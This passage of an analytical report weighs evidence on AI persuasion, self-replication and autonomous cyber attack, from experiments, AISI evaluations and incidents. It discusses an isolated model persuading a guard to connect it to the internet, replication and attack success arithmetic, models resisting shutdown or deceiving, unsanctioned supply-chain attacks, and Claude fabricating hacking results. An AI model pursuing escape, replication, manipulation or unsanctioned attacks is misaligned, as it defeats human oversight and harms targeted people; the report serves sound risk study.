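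Most participants had a written conversation with one of 19 language models, which argued for a given position on one of 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

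The experiments varied the size of the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the person:

| What changed | Change in effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, across all models | +1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 |
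| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | +0.63 |
| Extra training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Information about the person | +0.43 |

All of these gains are statistically distinguishable from zero except the one from training on successful conversations.

Training computation is a reasonable stand-in for general ability because the two are almost perfectly correlated in base models. The cleanest comparison is among open models that the researchers gave the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in computation made these models 1.83 points more persuasive, so persuasiveness does rise with general ability when everything else stays the same.

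Among models that commercial developers had trained in their own ways, the estimated gain from scale was 0.32 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85, which is compatible with no benefit and with one as large as in the open models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which used about five times the training computation, and 9.1 for Grok 3, which used about twelve times. The March version and an older version of GPT-4o probably differ only in their post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. On the fitted line for all models, matching the newer version's gain over the older one through scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation. This doesn't prove that OpenAI improved persuasion separately, because the newer version may also have been better at other things.

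The experiment with a second model is better evidence that developers can make a model more persuasive without improving its other abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations and trained a *reward model* to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would change their mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 to about 9 points, without making it better at mathematics or programming. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose training took about 50 times as much computation, had an equally large effect.

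Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. They may be right, but their reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a much larger one to judge its replies. Repeating the procedure would also require tens of thousands of conversations with records of how much each person's opinion changed. The gains in commercial models were much smaller, possibly because each model's replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

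#### Facts and false claims

The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Both instructions did better than some techniques that sound more like skilled manipulation, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views before arguing.

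Tailoring arguments to the individual also added very little. No method of personalisation added more than one point, including one in which the model received the person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine further details, such as age, education and party. The models in these experiments persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information, whereas fears of AI persuasion often involve a machine that finds and exploits weaknesses in a person's character.

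Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so part of this association could reflect another feature of fact-filled replies, such as a more authoritative tone.

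The claims were often inaccurate. An AI fact-checker judged 81 per cent of 466,769 claims to be more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The proportion of accurate claims was lower for some of the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

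False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that produce more claims may run out of true ones that support their case. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

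### AI against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI compares with people who persuade for a living, which none of the evidence above establishes. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The first three covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or return the Parthenon Marbles. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had instructions to use facts and evidence. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

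The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives. The researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten issues and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The top four persuaders in each of these groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

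| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the others come from a combined analysis of the first three. Even the most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments.

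In the coaching, debaters used a program to practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

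#### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would have taken almost nine minutes, in a conversation that typically lasted 14. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the same AI models match the debaters, with replies of about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

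This comes close to holding ability fixed while varying speed, which very few studies of AI risk do. At a human pace, the models were about as persuasive as champions who had spent weeks preparing. Nearly all of their lead came from writing more in the time available. Speed helped because the models could draw on so much relevant knowledge, and someone who typed as fast but knew nothing about pensions would have gained little from it.

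The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects, but the counts of claims suggest that length mattered a good deal. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, though they found it more human. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. On that scale each doubling adds the same amount, so the tenth claim helps more than the fortieth. If claims explain the whole 4.2-point difference between the fast and slow versions, each doubling added about 2.6 points.

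On Legg and Hutter's definition, choosing to send a long, informative reply counts towards intelligence, but sending it quickly does not. In a short conversation, a person can send such a reply only by writing quickly.

The experiment's rules increased the human persuaders' disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send 300 words almost as quickly as an AI, and might close much of the gap without becoming more intelligent or using AI.

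In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The effects had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. AI's advantage in these experiments was therefore mainly in changing opinions temporarily.

### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. People who had talked to the AI gave about 17p more than a control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 6p more.

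Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 10.8p is fairly secure, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p, but the true ratio could be well below or far above three because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere between almost nothing and 12.8p. The canvassers were also working in writing, although canvassing mostly depends on talking. When participants received another £1 a few months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

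The fourth experiment had no slowed-down AI, so it did not test whether the volume of facts also explains this result. An earlier pair of experiments gives some reason for caution about that explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website.

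Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing people's opinions about a petition, but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The models were therefore often getting sympathetic people to act, which is easier than converting opponents.

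Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, these figures can't rule out a moderate correlation, and even a strong one would have been hard to see because the strategies differed little in their effect on signing. Even so, studies of whether AI can get people to act should measure behaviour directly rather than infer it from changes in opinion.

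### Persuasion against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought that chance limits what anyone can achieve in these areas, and that people are already near the limit.

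The donation experiment is a weak test of the second prediction. Giving money away leaves the donor poorer, but people often do it voluntarily, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected when an earlier test let people give a £20 bonus to charity. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. Someone who hears what 50p can do for a child and decides to give it has acted on a value they probably already held, and would hardly miss the money. The disappearance of the effect months later doesn't settle the matter, since people can stop giving without regretting what they gave. A better test would ask for a sum large enough to hurt the donor financially, or for help with a cause the donor opposed.

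Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. On a random half of the questions, a persuader tried to steer the quiz taker to the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful. They gave the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was misleading them and 35 per cent of the time when a person was. Some of these answers would have been wrong without a persuader, so persuasion explains only part of each figure, but it does explain the gap between them.

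A quiz taker who picks the wrong answer loses money but doesn't choose to lose it. This is a small example of acting against one's own interest if the phrase includes harming oneself because of a false belief, but not if it only means doing so knowingly. Most fraud is an example in the same broader sense, because the victim typically believes that a transfer will protect or increase their savings. The broader sense matters more for safety. Neither experiment fully tests the prediction, because the human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers, and the debaters and canvassers never had to persuade anyone to lose money by mistake. Unlike the human persuaders, Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, probably because people noticed its bad advice.

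The results are harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind the prediction. In written argument about politics, an AI beat every group of people it was compared with, mainly because it was faster. This supports the AI Futures Project's objection that the best human performance so far need not be the limit. The experiments also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the slowed-down AI only matched the debaters. Skilled people may be close to the limit when arguments are made 50 words at a time.

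#### Forecasting

Contests between human and AI forecasters are the natural test of the other prediction. They often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and lower is better. The second term is the part that no forecaster can remove. When q is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22. If trained teams have already made the first term this small, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, even a perfect AI could only win by a small margin, and a contest would need a great many questions to detect it.

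The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example with perhaps little room for improvement, but points out that the apparent limit has moved before. It moved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and again when the website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The part of the error that seems to be due to chance isn't completely fixed either, because the probability of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks like a coin toss to someone who reads the polls may look almost settled to someone with good data on every voter. A system that could read far more than any team might therefore predict some of what seemed to be pure chance. A system that beat only individual forecasters would not refute the prediction, which concerns teams with tools.

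### Reaching people outside an experiment

The researchers paid people to take part in all of these experiments. Outside an experiment, the persuader first has to get someone's attention and keep it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use simulations based on real campaign figures to estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Better models may have lowered the chatbot cost since then. But the number of copies still matters less here than in some other kinds of attack, because a company that runs a million persuaders at once has to find someone willing to listen to each of them for ten minutes.

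These experiments also left out the opposing side. In a real campaign, voters hear from both sides, which may be using the same AI, and the two effects could largely cancel out. If both sides depend on one company's models, that company can influence the outcome by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues note this possibility and a more hopeful one, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and people without lawyers compete with richer opponents.

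The models also argued because researchers told them to, so the results measure their ability to persuade rather than their tendency to try. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether those techniques change what people believe and do. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in three countries, and some of the participants' decisions have real stakes.

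The most important case for the standard argument is an isolated model persuading one of its keepers to connect it to the internet. Experiments that average results over thousands of volunteers don't come close to testing this. A volunteer loses nothing by changing their mind about the monarchy, but a guard who opens a secure system may lose their job. The guard also knows that the request is forbidden and can ask a colleague before acting. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and trained staff would presumably know a lot about the tricks an AI might try. However, a guard might talk to the same system every day for years, and an experiment with a single 14-minute conversation can't measure the effect of trust built up over that time.

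An isolated model also has to persuade only one guard. If one guard in a thousand would give in, the average effect would be too small for any of these experiments to detect, but an AI that could approach a thousand guards would probably find at least one who would. The guards' best protection would be to report every attempt, because after the first report the others would know what to expect.

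## Tests of self-replication and cyber attack in closed environments

If a guard did connect an isolated model to the internet, the model would need computers to run on and might have to break into other people's to get them. Karnofsky's scenario of a takeover that starts with a single copy requires a model that can both copy itself and hack into computers. Releasing a model to test these skills would be irresponsible, so researchers build closed networks and tell the model to attempt parts of each task there. The tests measure capability and reveal little about what a model would try on its own. Many of the published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

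### Can a model copy itself?

To spread across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights and some computers, install a working copy on them and keep it running. AISI's benchmark RepliBench divides this into 20 evaluations, with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial companies require. In the standard argument's terms, it tests whether a capable system can gain affordances that nobody gave it.

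According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. General software skill rose over much the same period. In late 2023 the best models completed under 5 per cent of programming tasks that take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 per cent. We would expect both to rise if the skills for replication came with general ability, but this is weak evidence of a connection because almost every score rose in those years.

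A model that scores 60 per cent could succeed much less often in a real attempt to copy itself, because every stage has to succeed in order, without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would complete the sequence 13 per cent of the time. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. If the last stage succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the overall figure would fall to 4 per cent. AISI also warns that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and it considered the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

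Copying differs from most tasks because each success leads to more attempts. Suppose each copy makes m attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt works with probability p. Each copy then produces mp new ones on average. If mp is below 1, the population dies out, and if it is above 1, the population tends to grow until it runs short of hardware or people find a better defence. With p at 13 per cent, seven attempts give 0.91 new copies and eight give 1.04. Near this threshold, a slightly more capable model or a slightly slower response could determine whether the population dies out or grows. RepliBench provides some evidence about p but none about m, which depends on how quickly people react.

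### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Most hacking tests give a model one problem at a time. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos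 Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, on a network that includes industrial equipment. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts each, chance could account for the difference between three successes and six. But a small improvement at each step can also produce a large one over a long sequence. If every step has the same probability s of success, the probability of finishing is

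$$s^{32}$$

In an attack of 32 steps, a model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step would finish 3 per cent of its attempts. At 96.3 per cent per step it would finish 30 per cent, and at 98.4 per cent, 60 per cent. General ability could therefore rise fairly smoothly while the ability to carry out a whole attack appeared within a few months.

Cheating also makes these scores harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a route the designers overlooked has shown some skill, but perhaps not the skill they meant to test.

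### Longer runs and more attempts

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that testers can use extra computation in two ways. They can let one attempt run longer, so that the model has time to explore and correct its mistakes, or they can run many shorter attempts and see whether any succeeds. No model that AISI tested finished the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose an attacker using the first version of Mythos Preview had 300 million tokens, and the model's true success rate with 100 million was 30 per cent. Three attempts of 100 million tokens would have a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. Twelve attempts of 25 million tokens would use the same amount of computation and probably all fail.

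On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated how long a task each model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert:

| Model | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

This is the closest these tests come to directly substituting quantity for ability. With 20 times as much computation, the weaker model could do tasks twice as long as the stronger model could on the small budget. But when both had the large budget, the stronger model's lead grew from a factor of 3 to 3.5. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

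Each further gain also requires more tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, success rates rose by about the same amount every time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50 per cent.

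Older models gained less from a larger budget. Until late 2025, many of them stopped improving early because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long periods. The benefit of extra computation therefore depends on a model's ability, and also on the kind of work. When AISI tried larger budgets in other fields, models kept improving at programming and mathematics, where they can often check their own work, but every model levelled off within its usual budget on a set of healthcare questions.

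Developers often surround a model with a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and helps it divide up a task, and this can also substitute for ability. On a standard test of software engineering, AISI found that a new model with a very simple scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best agent, an older model with a better scaffold. The advantage of better scaffolds was largest in late 2024 and may since have narrowed.

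#### Cheaper, weaker models

Tests of models whose weights anyone can download give the clearest evidence that more computation doesn't always make up for a model's weakness. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the 32-step attack with the usual limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with plenty of tokens left, and V4-Pro did worse.

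GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on single hacking tasks but did worse on the long attack. This suggests that skill at the individual steps isn't enough to complete a long attack, and that a separate ability to keep a plan going may matter. But AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lost track of its plan or because it couldn't solve one technical problem. AISI also treats the long-attack comparison as weaker evidence than the single-task results because it has so few simulated networks.

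A full-length attempt cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If V4-Pro had a 1 per cent chance of finishing each time, at least one of those 71 attempts would succeed about half the time, but if it always stalled at the same obstacle, none would. Ten failures are too few to distinguish these cases, because even a model that finished one attempt in ten would fail ten times in a row 35 per cent of the time. If Opus 4.6 had that success rate, an attacker would need about 22 attempts, costing $1,900, for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If its true rate was one in a thousand, the same chance would cost about $200,000.

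Cheap models have a much clearer advantage on tasks they can already do. On tasks that both V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time, the average cost was $0.28 for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus. For the same money, V4-Pro could do about 45 times as many of these tasks, which would suit an attacker with many easy targets.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the technology writer Drew Breunig, who infers from the Mythos results that to protect a system, its owner must now spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. This seems roughly right when both sides have the same model and the model keeps finding flaws as the budget grows. But if the defender's model always misses a flaw that the attacker's model can find, spending more tokens on it won't help, and the defender needs a better model or another way to protect the system.

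### How good is the evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties to judge how well studies like these support fears of losing control of AI. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. Three reviewers independently graded each study for *construct validity* (whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure), *content validity* (whether it covers all the important parts of that property) and *external validity* (whether the result would hold in real use).

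For each kind of validity, a study could be "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If most of the grades were "caution", the evidence counted as "weakly plausible" when it pointed towards the property and "weakly implausible" when it pointed against it. Two or more grades of "reasonable" changed "weakly" to "highly". Uuk and colleagues then combined the judgements for each property. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all:

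| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in the reward used for training | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
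| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The verdicts are grades of the evidence, not probabilities. If every AI system could persuade people but all the experiments were artificial, persuasion would still be only "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", but this summarises the separate verdicts and is not a calculation of combined risk, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties work together.

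The verdict on replication reflects a disagreement between two studies with the same grade. Pan and colleagues reported evidence that models could replicate themselves, while Black and colleagues, who introduced RepliBench in 2025, found that models still fell short. The two results may be compatible, since RepliBench tests many separate tasks and Pan and colleagues tested fewer but more complete scenarios. A model might be able to copy itself in a prepared setting but unable to rent a server. RepliBench scores also kept rising, so an early result against replication is weak evidence about later models.

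Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its situation, is the most disputed property. The study that reviewers graded highest found that models failed tests of it, but the verdict would change to "weakly plausible" if the reviewers graded more generously. Scores on another situational awareness test correlated moderately with scores on a general knowledge test. Uuk and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt what the situational awareness test measures. It could equally mean that situational awareness rises with general ability, in which case measuring general ability would give some warning of it.

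The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models that finished the 32-step attack. Later evidence on situational awareness also conflicts with its verdict. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. One demonstration doesn't outweigh several studies, but it makes the verdict a poor guide to current systems.

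None of the 19 studies received the best grade for external validity. Perhaps no study of replication can, because the most realistic test would be to let a model spread across real computers. Uuk and colleagues accept that responsible research may never produce strong evidence about the most dangerous properties, even if models have them. Real attacks by AI agents provide evidence that is unavailable from tests in closed environments.

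### Access, defenders and motive

In the 32-step attack, AISI gave every model access to the network and told it to attack. No staff were watching for intruders, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. AISI can't say how the model would do against a well-defended company.

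These conditions probably exaggerate the value of repeated attempts more than the value of ability. In the simulation, the twentieth attempt is as easy as the first, whereas a real company might change every password after a clumsy first attempt.

People who want to misuse a model also have to get past its safeguards, which do not reliably improve with capability. AISI found that differences in models' scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the differences in how well they resisted attempts to get help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues also found a weak relationship between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can remove many of its safeguards and run it without supervision. AISI estimates that the best models with published weights are four to seven months behind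 the leading closed models at hacking. Hacking abilities that a few companies control today may therefore soon be available to anyone who can afford the computers.

Following an instruction to attack is different from choosing to attack. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (software that other organisations install and trust) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence about propensity as well as capability, but a comparison within one company's models can't show whether the change came from greater ability or different training.

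Danger in these tests clearly rises with ability, since the newest models complete attacks that older ones did not and make better use of extra computation. It is less clear that *general* ability is responsible. Developers have trained recent models heavily on programming, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare models with similar general scores but different amounts of programming training. Quantity makes a large difference on tasks where a model already has some chance of success, especially when it can work without interruption. The importance of access is harder to estimate, because AISI gave every model network access at the start and never tested them without it.

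## Real incidents in which number and speed mattered

Real incidents can help with the questions about motive and access that AISI's tests leave open, although nobody designs them to separate one cause from another. One way to learn from an incident is to imagine it with a single thing changed, and to ask whether it would still have happened:

- with one slow instance of the same program, which tests the importance of number and speed;
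- with as many instances of a much weaker program, which tests the importance of ability;
- without the access that the program had.

A harmful event may depend on all three, and the record is often too thin for a firm answer.

### Programs that nobody calls intelligent

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the machines it could infect. In their announcement to network operators, NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), they put the number of infected machines at 75,000 or more.

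Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as much as a few lines of text, and it chose its targets at random. There are about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the kind it used, so only about one guess in 57,000 would have found a vulnerable machine. To double every 8.5 seconds at those odds, each copy must have tried several thousand addresses a second. Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes

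$$\log_2 75{,}000 \approx 16.2$$

doublings, or about 2.3 minutes at the initial pace. Slammer took longer because its own traffic clogged the network. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed ten hours for the same growth. Yet Code Red eventually infected more than 359,000 machines, far more than Slammer. Speed didn't make Slammer spread further, but it left people no time to react. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, describe the human response as ineffective.

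The worm did its harm by overloading networks and disabling database servers, although it contained no instructions to damage anything. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in remarks published by SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of every infected machine.

Even at full speed, a single copy of Slammer that couldn't reproduce would have needed about ten days to try every internet address, and somebody would probably have switched it off by then. Slammer was a very weak program that could do only one thing. All the skill went into writing it, and copying then made that skill available on 75,000 machines. It could infect them only because of a flaw in one company's software.

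The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 depended on speed more than on copying. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every transaction on that day and the three days before in an important market for S&P 500 futures, contracts whose price follows the shares of 500 large American companies. On 6 May, a large automated program was rapidly selling these contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, kept to their usual pattern of trading as prices fell.

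In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders made the crash worse but did not set it off. In 2014, they explained that the traders had contributed by "demanding immediacy", which means trading at once against the offers already in the market, before slower traders could. The slower traders bore the cost of the price changes that followed.

If the selling program had spread its sales over several days, prices would presumably have fallen less, though one crash is not enough evidence to estimate how much less. Weaker programs would have caused the crash just as well, and a more intelligent selling program might have prevented harm by detecting the collapse in prices and stopping. The programs also needed a direct connection to the exchange, which their owners had given them.

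Slammer and the Flash Crash show that software can do great harm with very little intelligence. But both ended quickly, partly because the programs involved could do so few things. Once network operators blocked the one kind of message that Slammer sent, it had no other way to spread. An AI agent that can try a different method is harder to stop.

### An espionage campaign with human supervisors

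In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

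Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the review took 5 to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one person could supervise 18 to 30 such jobs at once, provided the reviews didn't overlap. A very small team could therefore have handled all 30 targets.

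At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that human hackers could not possibly have matched this speed. Anthropic also treats the pace as proof that Claude was working autonomously. But human hackers use scanning programs that can easily make several requests a second, and Slammer made thousands a second with no intelligence. If Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is based largely on counting requests, it may exaggerate Claude's contribution, because a person's few decisions could matter more than thousands of routine requests.

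The group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available hacking tools, which Claude operated and combined. Anthropic infers that hacking now depends less on technical invention than on organising common tools. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubts that the attackers got the models to do anything nobody else can, and the researcher Daniel Card calls the announcement a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. The Stack reports similar complaints, and quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as telling a worried senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him.

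These critics are right that outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures. An AI company has some interest in making its product look powerful, but Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The hackers therefore had to check everything it told them.

The number of targets mattered even if Claude did nothing that a skilled person couldn't do. If "a handful" means five, the group succeeded against about one target in six, so an attack on a single target would probably have failed. If the attacks were independent, trying 30 targets gave the group a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success. One slow instance of Claude might still have got into one of these organisations eventually.

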